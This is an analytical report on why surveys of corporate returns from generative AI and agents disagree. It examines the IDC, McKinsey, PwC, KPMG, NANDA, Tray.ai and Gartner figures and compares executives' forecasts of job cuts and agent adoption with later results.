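The 727% that Google Cloud quotes from a study it sponsored is the only figure here that comes from a calculation. Schubmehl, Szurley and Gohring (2025), in *The Business Value of Google Cloud Generative AI*, estimated it for the market research firm IDC after interviewing nine organisations in March 2025 that had successfully deployed Google Cloud's generative AI. The organisations had an average of 31 uses for it, and the interviewers asked each about its most successful and widely used one.

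The analysts estimated the benefits and costs over three years and reduced later amounts by 12% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less. On average, benefits came to $13.40 million per organisation and costs to $1.62 million:

(13.40 − 1.62) ÷ 1.62 ≈ 727%

Parts of the method are careful. The costs can include migration, planning, consulting and training as well as Google's fees. The analysts also counted only 15% of the value of the time saved, assuming that extra work brings profit at a typical operating margin. Users of the systems did as much extra work as 208 more people would have added to a staff of 573. That work would be worth about $14.6 million a year at the assumed cost of $70,000 per employee, but the analysts counted $2.2 million. They applied the same 15% to additional revenue.

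The selection of projects matters much more than any of these choices. Suppose one of the nine organisations had funded eight projects at $1.62 million each, and only the best one had produced any return. The programme would have cost $12.96 million in total, and its ROI would be about 3%. The real organisations' other projects were surely not all worthless, but the return on the best project is a poor guide to the average return.

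Schubmehl and colleagues also write that they *project* the three-year benefits. In the 2025 report, Google Cloud presents the 727% as ROI "achieved over three years on average by businesses with Google Cloud". This wording presents a projection as a result and extends it from the nine interviewed organisations to businesses in general. PPC Land went further and wrote that "independent research" validated Google Cloud's survey, though its next sentence describes the research as commissioned.

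Similar studies for the same sponsor produced much lower returns. IDC's *The Business Value of AI Hypercomputer* (2026) reports a 353% return over three years for Google's computing infrastructure for AI, and Forrester's model company earned 207% on customer-service software. The studies cover different products and buyers, so the gaps between their results are not errors. The gaps show that none of the three numbers is a general return on AI or a return on agents specifically.

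### Four kinds of measure

The table sorts the main figures by what the respondent or analyst had to do to produce them.

| Kind of measure | How the figure arises | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | An executive predicts a return | 59% within 12 months (KPMG, fourth quarter of 2025), about 82% within two to three years (Korst and Puntoni) |
| Perceived benefit | An executive notices an improvement and does not have to subtract its cost | 66% of adopters (PwC), 76% (KPMG, global survey), 94% (Google Cloud, 2026) |
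| Perceived return | An executive judges that AI is paying off | 74% and 88% for generative AI and 27–36% for four types of agent (Google Cloud, 2025), 74% (Korst and Puntoni), 84% with rising returns (Google Cloud, 2026), 7% with "established ROI" (KPMG, global survey) |
| Calculated return | An analyst estimates gains and costs in money | 727% over three years (Schubmehl and colleagues) |

KPMG's 62% belongs in two rows because it combines expected returns with perceived ones. The Wharton survey's 74% partly reflects perceived benefits, since it counts operational improvements. The 727% is the size of a return, while all the other figures are shares of respondents, so it can't be compared with the 74%.

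### Perceptions as early indicators

Perceived measures are available sooner than financial ones. A manager can notice within weeks that an agent is clearing a backlog of invoices, while the accounts may show a loss until the company has recovered the cost of integration. Companies that insisted on a reliable ROI would cancel some good projects in their first year. Google Cloud gives this reason for asking about productivity and customer experience, which it calls "leading indicators of financial performance".

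Some benefits are also hard to put a price on. In KPMG's American survey for the first quarter of 2026, 59% of leaders named the difficulty of quantifying indirect or long-term benefits as a barrier to demonstrating ROI, up from 34%. Faster decisions, for example, may be worth a great deal to a company, but their value doesn't appear on an invoice. Leaving such benefits out of the calculation counts them as zero, which may be less accurate than an executive's guess.

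Perceptions are more useful for comparing groups than for estimating actual returns. Korst and Puntoni found that 88% of respondents in technology and telecommunications reported a positive return, compared with 54% in retail. If executives in both industries exaggerate to a similar degree, the 34-point gap is still informative even though neither figure is accurate. It would be less informative if technology executives were more enthusiastic and so exaggerated more, which is quite possible.

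Google Cloud's surveys offer little support for the idea that perceived benefits come before financial ones. In 2024, 71% of executives reported improved productivity from generative AI. If perceived productivity were a leading indicator, a level that high should have been followed by a rise in the share reporting business growth from generative AI, yet that share fell from 63% in 2024 to 56% in 2025. But the sample had changed a great deal, with the United States supplying 10% of respondents in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and a year may be too short for productivity to affect growth.

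Executives' estimates of the size of a benefit deserve much less trust than their reports that one exists. In Google Cloud's 2025 survey, 39% of those reporting higher productivity, or about 27% of all respondents, said it had at least doubled. By comparison, Schubmehl and colleagues found an average gain of 36% among users of the most successful projects at nine satisfied customers.

The estimates for revenue are further apart. About a third of all respondents to Google Cloud's survey said generative AI had raised their company's annual revenue by 6% or more. At the nine organisations in the IDC study, the best project added an average of $9.2 million a year, or about 0.1% of their average revenue of $7.7 billion. Even if all 31 uses at an average organisation had added as much as the best one, the total would be less than 4% of revenue.

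## Why some surveys find returns at most companies and others at few

In 2026, 80% of respondents to McKinsey's survey who used AI in their own jobs said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents to the same survey said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. McKinsey collected both answers in the same five weeks from largely the same people, so a difference in sponsor or sample can't explain the gap. Surveys that find benefits at most companies usually ask about a person's work, a single project or a general impression, while those that find them at fewer than half ask about the whole company's revenue, costs or profit.

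### Any profit and a significant profit

The 39% that Singla and colleagues reported for 2025 and the 37% for 2026 cover any positive effect on EBIT, however small. Chance could easily produce a two-point fall in samples of this size.

The other 61% and 63% probably include some respondents who did not know whether AI had earned their company anything. A separate question in 2025 gives an idea of how many. When asked what AI had done to profitability over the past year, 26% of respondents at AI-using organisations did not know, 36% said it had improved, 36% saw no effect and 2% said it had got worse. Among those who gave a definite answer, almost half reported an improvement.

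McKinsey classes respondents as AI high performers only if they attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and also describe the value as "significant". This is a much harder test, and about 6% passed it in each year. In 2026 that was 92 people, or 6% of the 1,521 respondents whose organisations use AI. McKinsey calls the figure a share of all survey respondents, but 92 out of 1,719 is closer to 5% before weighting. On either base, the stricter test lowers the result from more than a third to about a twentieth.

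### What happened when McKinsey changed its question

McKinsey also asks whether AI has lowered costs or raised revenue within business functions. In 2025 it asked about individual uses of AI and combined the answers into a figure for each function. In 2026 it asked about the function as a whole, and it says so in a note under the charts. In both years it asked about the past 12 months and surveyed only respondents whose organisations used AI in that function.

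| Share reporting a benefit | 2025, built up from individual uses | 2026, asked about the whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs, range across 11 functions | 44–56% | 25–41% |
| Lower costs, average of the functions | 50% | 33% |
| Higher revenue, range across 7 functions | 52–67% | 23–37% |
| Higher revenue, average of the functions | 60% | 30% |

The 2026 figures are sums of the three size bands in McKinsey's charts, so rounding may put them off by a point. Even so, the highest share reporting lower costs in any business function in 2026 is below the lowest in 2025. Software engineering, manufacturing and IT had the highest shares in 2025, at 54% to 56% each. In 2026, their shares were 33%, 37% and 28%, respectively.

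For example, a hypothetical marketing department uses AI for three tasks. Each year, writing advertisements with AI saves $30,000, making product images with it has no effect on costs, and ranking sales leads with it costs $50,000 more than it saves. Depending on the survey's wording, the head of marketing would report one saving when asked about each use, or a $20,000 increase in costs when asked about the whole department. McKinsey does not explain how it combined the individual uses, but if one saving was enough for a function to count as saving money, its 2025 figures have the same "at least one" problem as Google Cloud's 74%.

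The alternative is that AI really did save less money in 2026. Michael Chui of McKinsey writes that companies' use of tokens, the small units of text that AI providers charge for, has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. That could have raised costs, especially in software engineering, where coding agents use many tokens. But token costs can't explain why the revenue figures halved. And if AI had stopped paying off in so many functions, the share reporting an effect on EBIT should have dropped too, but it barely moved.

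The surveys were a year apart and most of the respondents were different, so the new question may not account for the whole fall, but it probably accounts for most of it. This comparison is the best available evidence of how much wording matters here, and it suggests an effect of perhaps 15 to 20 points for costs and up to 30 for revenue.

### What chief executives told PwC

For *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI*, PwC asked 4,454 CEOs in 95 countries what impact AI had had on the revenue and costs of their company as a whole in the previous 12 months. The CEOs answered between 30 September and 10 November 2025, and PwC weighted their answers by the size of each country's economy. Thirty percent said AI had increased revenue and 26% said it had lowered costs. Twelve percent reported both benefits and 56% reported neither.

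The full breakdown is more informative than the headline.

| | Costs fell | No change in costs | Costs rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| No change in revenue | 13% | 42% | 12% |

About 2% reported lower revenue, and rounding accounts for most of the rest. The 56% with neither benefit therefore includes two different groups. AI had changed neither revenue nor costs at 42% of all companies, and had raised costs without increasing revenue at about 12%. Only the second group had clearly lost money on AI over the year. The 9% with higher revenue and higher costs could have gained or lost money overall.

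The same answers show that 44% of companies had at least one benefit (30% + 26% − 12%). PwC's press release, *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026), splits this group into 12% with both gains and 33% with only one, which add up to 45% because of rounding. A vendor with the same data might well have led with the 44%.

A CEO whose company saved a little money may still have answered "no change". Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI* reports that PwC counted only changes of 2% or more as an increase or a decrease. Neither PwC's report nor its press release gives this threshold, though the release describes the 56% as seeing no "significant" financial benefit. PwC's *29th CEO Survey*, a page on the British results, calls the middle answer "little to no change", which 74% of British CEOs chose for revenue and 60% for costs. This wording suggests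 that the middle category included small changes. The 2% figure is likely correct, but only Search Engine Journal gives it, so it is unconfirmed.

### The follow-up in 2026

PwC surveyed 351 of the same CEOs again between 15 May and 22 June 2026. PwC (2026) reports that 18% had lower costs, 4% had higher revenue and 9% had both. The first two figures must exclude CEOs with both benefits, because the 9% with both is larger than the 4% with higher revenue. In total, 31% had some gain.

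PwC says the overall picture has not changed dramatically, because "about one-third" of CEOs had reported a gain in late 2025, but the original figure was 44%. PwC may have mistakenly used the 33% who reported exactly one benefit, or the 351 CEOs may have reported fewer gains than the full sample the first time. PwC does not publish those CEOs' earlier answers. If those answers were typical, the share with a gain fell by 13 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 5 points. The share with higher revenue would have fallen from 30% to 13%, while the share with lower costs stayed at about 27%.

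PwC also reports that 39% of the CEOs "maintained or improved" a positive impact, and says AI raised revenue or cut costs at their companies. That does not match the 31%. Perhaps the 39% includes companies that moved from a loss to no change, but PwC doesn't explain the difference.

The most useful result is that 51% of the CEOs had moved between reporting a positive impact, no change and a negative impact in about eight months. PwC takes this as a sign that the value of AI is moving between companies, and some of it surely is. But a CEO who estimates the effect from memory may give a different answer eight months later even if nothing has happened, and a company whose saving goes from 1.9% to 2.1% of its costs would cross the reported threshold. So one CEO's answer is weak evidence about that company, though the share of several thousand CEOs who give the same answer can still be informative.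 The movement also weakens PwC's comparisons between everyone else and the "vanguard", the 12% with both benefits, because many of the vanguard might not have qualified if PwC had asked them again in the spring.

### How a 20% saving can disappear

Take the firm from the earlier EBIT example, with $100 million in revenue, $90 million in operating costs and $10 million in operating profit. Its customer-service department accounts for 5% of costs, or $4.5 million. AI cuts the department's costs by 20%, after paying for the AI itself. The effect on the firm's total costs is:

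0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

The firm saves $900,000 a year, but three people there could truthfully report this in different ways. The head of customer service would report a large saving, in the top band of McKinsey's question about functions. The CEO, answering PwC's survey with a 2% threshold, would report no change in costs. The finance director, answering McKinsey's survey, would say that AI contributed $0.9 million of a $10.9 million profit, or about 8% of EBIT, which is enough to meet the financial half of McKinsey's high-performer test.

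So a threshold of 5% of EBIT can be easier to reach than a 2% cut in costs, because profit is usually much smaller than total costs. At this firm, AI would have to save about $530,000 to reach 5% of EBIT but $1.8 million to cut costs by 2%.

Time saved by individual employees shrinks even more on the way to the accounts. Suppose that 60% of the firm's employees use AI, that each of them saves two hours in a 40-hour week, and that pay makes up half of all costs. The saved time is worth:

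0.60 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5% of total costs

That is $1.35 million, which is below the 2% threshold even if the firm turns every saved hour into lower spending. If it does so for a third of the hours, it saves $450,000, or about 4% of EBIT before software costs. Sixty percent of the staff could then say that AI had made them more productive, while the CEO could say that it had made no difference to costs. If anyone had worked out the effect on EBIT, the finance director would be among the majority of McKinsey's 39% who put it at less than 5%.

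### The claim that 95% get no return

The best-known low figure comes from a much weaker study, the NANDA project's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95% of organisations had no return on generative AI. Between January and June 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They called the results preliminary.

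The one chart in the report that could support the claim shows only how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task, built in-house or bought | 60% | 20% | 5% |

If all these percentages have the same base, the 95% are the organisations without a successful task-specific tool. They consist of 40% that had never looked into one, another 40% that had looked but not run a pilot, and 15% that had run a pilot without success. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded.

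The 95% figure also does not reflect the 40% of organisations that had successfully implemented general-purpose tools. Challapally and colleagues set these tools aside because they mainly improve individual productivity, not profit. Yet they accepted a productivity gain alone as success for task-specific tools, which qualified if users or executives had remarked on "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact" (P&L is profit and loss).

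The report describes the 5% differently elsewhere. In the summary, it is the share of pilots "extracting millions in value" and, a few lines later, the share of organisations whose tools reached production. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and the researchers measured the return six months after the pilot. A tool that saves a company $200,000 a year could meet all of these criteria except the first.

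Six months was also too short for many of the companies. According to the report, firms with over $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the short period may understate success, and that companies willing to be interviewed may differ from the rest.

Interviewers asked executives whether they had observed measurable ROI from any generative AI deployment. The answers could have tested the claim directly, but the report does not give the share who said yes. At least some must have, since the report describes companies that saved $2 million to $10 million a year on outside contractors.

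If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, the 5% represents two or three organisations. For three out of 52, the 95% confidence interval, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from about 1% to 16%. Only about ten of the organisations would have run a pilot, and for three successes out of ten, the interval runs from 7% to 65%. These intervals account only for chance. The report also says that sample sizes varied between categories, but it doesn't give them.

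### The critics and the reply

The report drew criticism within days. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who read the report several times but could not find where its 95% figure came from. Werbach pointed out that, under the report's own definition, an unsuccessful tool is not the same as one with zero returns. He called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

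Raynovich's own evidence is less convincing. His firm had collected more than 130 case studies in which companies reported gains from AI, but as he admits, it had gone looking for successes. He also misreads a chart that rates how much AI has disrupted each industry, on a scale that the report explains. He objects to the energy industry's score of zero because he takes it to mean that energy companies had no returns.

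In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin pointed out that the success rate among organisations that ran a pilot was 25%. He compared the 95% figure to claiming that nearly all users of a dating app have failing marriages, when most of them have never been on a date. But he then went too far the other way by saying that a quarter of custom AI applications rapidly turn a profit. The 25% is a share of organisations, not applications, and a productivity gain counted as success even without any profit.

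Press coverage made the study seem larger and its subject broader than they were. Fortune (2025), whose article spread the claim, reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while the report gives 52 and 153. Fortune also wrote that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve "rapid revenue acceleration", which is another definition of success.

NANDA does not seem to have answered Werbach publicly. *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, a copy of his post, includes a comment from a reader who had not heard back from the project either. MIT's press office said in December 2025 that the report was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed.

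The 5% is therefore a very rough estimate of the share of organisations that had a successful task-specific tool by mid-2025, and the 95% should not be read as the share that had no return. Other publishers have still relied on the NANDA study. PwC's report on its CEO survey links to the study on the page that mentions "mounting evidence" that isolated AI projects often fail to deliver measurable value.

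### The results side by side

The table orders the results from the highest share to the lowest. "Any" means that the publisher states no minimum size for the effect.

| What respondents reported | Level | Smallest effect that counts | Period | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher personal productivity (McKinsey, 2026) | Individual | Any | Not stated | AI users at all job levels | 80% |
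| Lower costs (Singla and colleagues) | Individual uses, combined by function | Any | 12 months | All job levels | 44–56% |
| Higher revenue or lower costs (PwC, 2025) | Company | Probably 2% | 12 months | CEOs | 44% |
| Lower costs (McKinsey, 2026) | Function | Any | 12 months | All job levels | 25–41% |
| Positive effect on EBIT (McKinsey, 2026) | Company | Any | Not stated | All job levels | 37% |
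| Higher revenue and lower costs (PwC, 2025) | Company | Probably 2% for each | 12 months | CEOs | 12% |
| High performance (McKinsey, 2026) | Company | 5% of EBIT and "significant" value | Not stated | All job levels | 6% |
| Success with a task-specific tool (Challapally and colleagues) | Tool | "Marked and sustained" | Six months after the pilot | Mainly interviewees | 5% |

The results differ mostly because surveys measure returns at different levels, such as individual work or company profit, and set different thresholds for how large a return must be to count. McKinsey's 80%, 37% and 6% come from one survey and are consistent, because AI can help most people at work, add something to profit at fewer companies, and add a lot at very few. PwC's 44% and 12% also come from counting the same answers in two ways.

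The period a survey asks about also matters, although it is harder to say by how much. If a company used AI to cut its customer-service costs in early 2024 and has kept them down since, its CEO could tell PwC in October 2025 that AI had not changed costs in the last 12 months. The same CEO would count the saving if asked about the return "to date", as in the Wharton survey. Questions about the past year will therefore miss more of the benefit as AI use continues, unless companies keep finding new savings.

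The respondents' rank does not explain the low figures. In the Wharton survey, more senior people were more positive about returns, so a survey of CEOs should have produced a high figure, but most CEOs in PwC's survey reported no benefit. Rank may have raised PwC's figures somewhat, but the question about revenue and costs evidently had a larger effect.

### Disagreements that remain

PwC's figure for costs looks too high next to McKinsey's figures for profit. At the firm in the example, a 2% cut in costs is worth $1.8 million, or about 15% of the resulting EBIT. A 2% cut would be worth more than 5% of EBIT at any company whose operating profit is less than about a quarter of its revenue, as at most companies. If 26% of companies had lowered their costs by 2% or more, at least about that many should have told McKinsey that AI accounted for at least 5% of EBIT. But Singla and colleagues found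 that most of the 39% with any effect put it below 5%, so fewer than 20% can have reported 5% or more.

The difference has several possible explanations. The CEOs may have ignored the threshold or never seen one. They may have been too optimistic about savings, or their companies may have spent the savings on something else before they could add to profit. McKinsey's lower-level respondents may have known less about profit. The published results don't show which of these explanations is right, but they suggest that many CEOs were giving an impression of their costs and hadn't calculated AI's effect on them.

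The gap between the Wharton survey and McKinsey's is larger. In the Wharton survey, 74% reported a positive return, while 39% of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect on EBIT in the same summer. These figures should be close if a positive return means that the gains from a company's AI projects as a whole exceed the costs, because profit must then rise at least a little. Leaving out people who did not know or said it was too early to tell makes little difference to the gap. Of the rest, about 86% reported a positive return to Wharton, and almost half told McKinsey that profitability had improved. Part of the gap may arise because Wharton surveyed only American companies with at least 1,000 employees. Much of the remainder probably arises because Wharton's question also accepted operational improvements as returns. If so, 74% is a reasonable estimate of the share of companies that are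 satisfied with generative AI, but it is too high for the share that have made money from it.

### Returns on AI and returns on agents

Almost none of these figures are about agents. McKinsey and PwC asked about AI in general, which includes older systems such as sales forecasting, and NANDA studied generative AI. Treating the figures as returns on agents would be misleading, as PwC's British results show. Twenty-one percent of British CEOs said AI had increased revenue, but PwC puts the share already getting measurable returns from deploying agentic AI at 8%. Another 36% were in the early stages of deploying it and 26% were planning to. So well over half of the CEOs who reported higher revenue from AI were not among those already getting measurable returns from agents.

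In McKinsey's surveys, many more large organisations were scaling agents in 2026 than in 2025, but the share of all respondents reporting an effect on EBIT did not rise. McKinsey does not publish the EBIT results by company size, so the share may have risen among large organisations and fallen among others. A year may also be too short for new agents to pay for themselves.

The other comparison is more favourable to agents. High performers were 2.7 times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents other than coding agents. But nearly three-quarters of high performers had also fundamentally redesigned how work is done, compared with a quarter of the others. They were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI. Agents may have contributed to their profits, or companies that were already profiting from AI may have been the first to buy agents.

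## Comparing executives' opinions and plans with later results

Surveys of agent adoption also ask executives what they think of agents and what their companies plan to do with them. Publishers often print these answers beside the figures for current use. The introduction to PwC's agent survey, for example, gives the share of executives planning to raise AI budgets over the following year (88%) just before the share whose companies are already adopting agents (79%). A few such plans and expectations can be compared with results from later surveys, and most of them were too ambitious.

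### Opinions, plans and reported facts

| Kind of answer | Example from PwC's survey | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 75% agree that agents will reshape the workplace more than the internet did | Perhaps a historian, in 20 years |
| Plan | 88% say AI budgets will rise over the next 12 months because of agents | The next budget |
| Reported fact | 79% say their company is adopting agents | A list of the company's agents |

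Executives' expectations for their own company, such as employing fewer people next year, fall somewhere between opinions and plans. An executive may be describing a decision the board has already made or only guessing.

PwC found that 71% of executives expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two years, or by April 2027. It defines AGI as AI that can think, learn and solve problems as broadly and flexibly as a human. Its arrival by then depends on a handful of AI developers, and a director at an insurer or a retailer has no inside knowledge of their work, so the 71% is weak evidence about AGI even if the forecast comes true. It is better evidence of executives' mood when they were deciding their budgets. The wording may also have raised the figure, because PwC asked whether respondents agreed with a statement, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

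Half of PwC's respondents agreed that agents would make their operating model unrecognisable within two years. But only 45% of adopters, or about 36% of all respondents, said their company was fundamentally rethinking its operating model and how people work. At least 14% of respondents therefore expected a transformation that their company did not seem to have begun.

Forty-six percent were concerned that their company might be falling behind competitors in adopting agents. Seventy-five percent were confident in their company's agent strategy, so at least 21% were both confident and worried. The concern doesn't show that these companies were behind, but it suggests pressure to move quickly, which could affect how executives answer questions about their plans.

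In PwC's survey, 67% of executives agreed that agents would drastically transform existing roles within 12 months, or by April 2026. By mid-2026, about 28% of organisations using AI had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it, up from about 22% in 2025, if McKinsey's figures for high performers and other AI users are combined. The two surveys can't be compared precisely, because McKinsey asked about workflows and any kind of AI, and PwC surveyed only Americans. Still, drastic change within a year seems to have been much less common than PwC's respondents expected.

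### Job cuts expected and reported

McKinsey provides the best test of executives' expectations because it asked about the same outcome before and after. In mid-2025, it asked respondents whose organisations used AI how they expected AI to change the total number of employees over the next year. In 2026, it asked how AI had changed that number over the past year and what respondents expected next.

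| Effect of AI on the number of employees | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease of more than 10% | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| Decrease of 3–10% | 20% | 8% | 26% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase of 3% or more | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction. Respondents who did not know can't explain the gap, because even if AI had reduced the workforce at all of their organisations, the total would be only 27%.

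Respondents overestimated job growth as well as job losses, though McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* presents the result as an overestimate of losses. Of the respondents, 13% expected AI to increase the workforce, and 8% reported that it had. In total, 45% expected the workforce to grow or shrink by at least 3%, and about half that share reported such a change. Respondents were therefore wrong mostly about how fast AI would change companies, and less about whether it would create or destroy jobs.

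Most respondents were different people in the two years, so a change in the sample could have caused the gap. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, which is strong evidence against that explanation. However, it has not published that group's percentages or how many individual forecasts came true.

The overall shares can still be used to estimate how accurate the forecasts could have been. If the repeat respondents answered like everyone else, 32 of every 100 expected a decrease and 14 reported one. At best, all 14 were among the 32, so 44% of the forecasts of a decrease came true. If the forecasts were unrelated to the results, about 14% would have come true by chance. The real figure is probably between the two, so an executive who expected AI to shrink the company was more likely to be wrong than right.

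The results for individual business functions are similar. In 2025, Singla and colleagues found that a median of 17% of respondents reported AI-related staff reductions in a function over the previous year, and a median of 30% expected them over the next year. In all 11 functions, the share reporting reductions in 2026 was smaller than the share that had expected them.

The miss did not make respondents more cautious. In 2026, 39% expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year. If the same proportion of that share materialises as last time, about 17% will report a decrease in 2027:

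39% × (14 ÷ 32) ≈ 17%

This correction is rough because it relies on a single year, and AI systems have improved a great deal since 2025. But it is a better guide than the uncorrected 39%.

Executives' expectations also vary with the question. In PwC's survey, two months before McKinsey's, 48% said they would probably increase headcount because of the changes agents would bring, compared with McKinsey's 13%. PwC does not mention a deadline or a minimum size for the increase, so eventually hiring two people to manage agents could count.

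### Plans to use agents in each function

McKinsey's 2025 survey also let respondents say that their organisation planned to use agents in a particular function within a year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), reproduces the results. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the shares of organisations that were scaling agents a year later. The table combines the two sets of figures for the six functions where agents were most common in 2025.

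| Function | Planning to use agents within a year, 2025 | Experimenting or piloting, 2025 | Scaling, 2025 | Scaling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 4% | 13% | 10% | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 5% | 18% | 8% | 11% |
| Marketing and sales | 5% | 17% | 7% | 8% |
| Service operations | 5% | 15% | 7% | 9% |
| Product and service development | 4% | 15% | 6% | 9% |
| Software engineering | 2% | 11% | 6% | 10% |

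These plans look modest beside those in vendors' surveys, and scaling grew by a similar amount. But we can't tell from the table whether the organisations that planned to use agents went on to do so. They planned to *use* agents, which could mean a small trial, while the 2026 results for each function cover only organisations that were scaling them. Most of the growth could have come from organisations that were already experimenting or running pilots. The results for software engineering suggest this, because it had the fewest planners and the largest increase.

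Results for whole organisations are more informative about new users. If we combine McKinsey's figures for large and small organisations, about 37% had no agents anywhere in 2025 and about 36% in 2026. Few organisations can have started using agents between those years, unless about as many others stopped.

### Tray.ai's 90%

Respondents to a survey by Tray.ai, which sells software for connecting business systems and building agents, had much bolder plans. *How enterprise teams are scaling AI agents*, a page on the company's website, reports that 90% of more than 1,000 IT leaders planned to deploy agents by the end of 2025. Tray.ai's *Survey* (2024), the December press release, describes the sample as 1,045 technology professionals at American organisations with at least 1,000 employees. They included 261 practitioners, such as developers and software engineers, so "leaders" overstates the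 seniority of some respondents.

Nobody seems to have asked the same people whether they carried out the plan. The nearest comparisons are with other surveys of large companies.

| Survey | Date | Companies | Working agents | Working agents or pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | Fourth quarter of 2025 | US, at least $1 billion in revenue | 26% | 88% |
| KPMG | First quarter of 2026 | US, at least $1 billion in revenue | 54% | 84% |
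| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Worldwide, at least $1 billion in revenue | 40–57% | 57% |

If "deploy" meant putting an agent to work, most of these results are far below the planned 90%, and the highest is 33 points short. If a pilot was enough, KPMG's figure for the end of 2025 nearly matches the plan, but only 73% of the large organisations in McKinsey's survey used agents at all, including in experiments, several months after the deadline.

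KPMG's surveys are the closest match in country and date, but they include only companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, and their deployment figure varies too much between quarters to be conclusive. The comparison is good enough to reject the idea that 90% of large American companies had agents doing real work by the end of 2025, but it can't show how many of Tray.ai's respondents missed their own target.

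The results also depend on what respondents meant by an agent. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 employees. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying *fully autonomous* agents, which Gartner defines as needing no human oversight. If Tray.ai's respondents were similar, most of them must have been planning agents that people would supervise.

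More than two-thirds of Tray.ai's respondents also expected agents to power more than a quarter of their companies' core processes by the end of 2025, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. This forecast appears to have come true in CrewAI's survey, but that survey may have covered only companies that already had agentic AI. McKinsey's results make the forecast look badly wrong, since no more than 12% of respondents were scaling agents in any one function in 2026. McKinsey's results deserve more weight because its sample is broader and it is clear which respondents its percentages are based on.

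### A forecast that was too low

Companies do sometimes adopt generative AI faster than they planned. 451 Research's *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (2025) reports that adoption exceeded even the ambitious plans organisations had made for 2024. It covers a survey of 1,006 midlevel and senior professionals in North America and Europe for S&P Global, the financial data company that owns 451 Research.

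According to S&P Global, 27% of organisations investing in AI had adopted generative AI throughout the organisation, and another 33% had adopted it in particular departments or projects. A year earlier the shares were 13% and 28%, so the total rose from 41% to 60%.

Generative AI may have beaten expectations because it is easier to introduce than an agent. A company can buy its staff access to a chatbot and count itself as a user the same day, but an agent that handles refunds needs access to the order and payment systems and rules for when to ask a person. In Tray.ai's survey, 42% of enterprises needed to connect their agents to at least eight data sources, and 86% needed to upgrade their existing technology first. Tray.ai sells a product for this problem, but agents do need such connections. Generative AI's success is therefore a poor reason to expect companies to meet their plans for agents.

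### Abandoned AI projects

The same research, S&P Global (2025), also reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42%. According to CIO Dive, the average organisation scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept, which are small trials meant to show that an idea can work.

CIO Dive described the 42% as a result for "this year", meaning 2025, but S&P Global ran the two surveys in late 2023 and late 2024. Few companies had working agents then, and KPMG put the share at 11% even among large American companies in early 2025. The 42% covers AI projects in general, so it does not measure the failure rate of agents.

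A company that abandons most of its AI projects has not necessarily failed with AI. Suppose one company tries 20 ideas, drops 11 and puts nine into use, while another tries two and drops one. Only the first counts towards the 42% of companies that abandoned most of their projects, although it has nine times as many working systems. That share should rise when companies start experimenting more, as they were doing in 2024. CIO Dive also reports that some enterprises have done better by dropping weaker projects to concentrate on a few.

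S&P Global calls the rise an increase in project failure rates and blames the rapid uptake of generative AI. "Failure" is a fair description for companies that spent heavily before giving up. But without knowing what the abandoned projects cost, or how many projects each company started, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase was waste and how much was cheap experimentation.

### Gartner's forecast of cancellations

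In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said most projects at the time were early experiments or proofs of concept that were "mostly driven by hype" and often a poor fit for the technology.

Gartner does not explain how it arrived at 40%. The only survey in its announcement is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organisation had made significant investments in agentic AI, 42% had made conservative ones, 8% had made none, and 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll did not cover cancellations, so the 40% is an expert judgement rather than a projection from data.

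The forecast will also be hard to check, because Gartner doesn't specify which projects it means. Suppose companies had 100 agent projects in June 2025 and cancel 45 of them by the end of 2027. In the meantime, they start another 300 and cancel 60 of those. The forecast would be right if it covers only the original projects, with a cancellation rate of 45%, but wrong if it covers all 400, with a rate of 26%.

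A 40% cancellation rate would not be unusual for early AI projects. Companies in S&P Global's survey had scrapped an average of 46% of their proofs of concept before Gartner made its forecast. In the same announcement, Gartner also predicted that a third of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. The forecast of cancellations is compatible with rapid growth, although people often quote it as a prediction that agents will fail.

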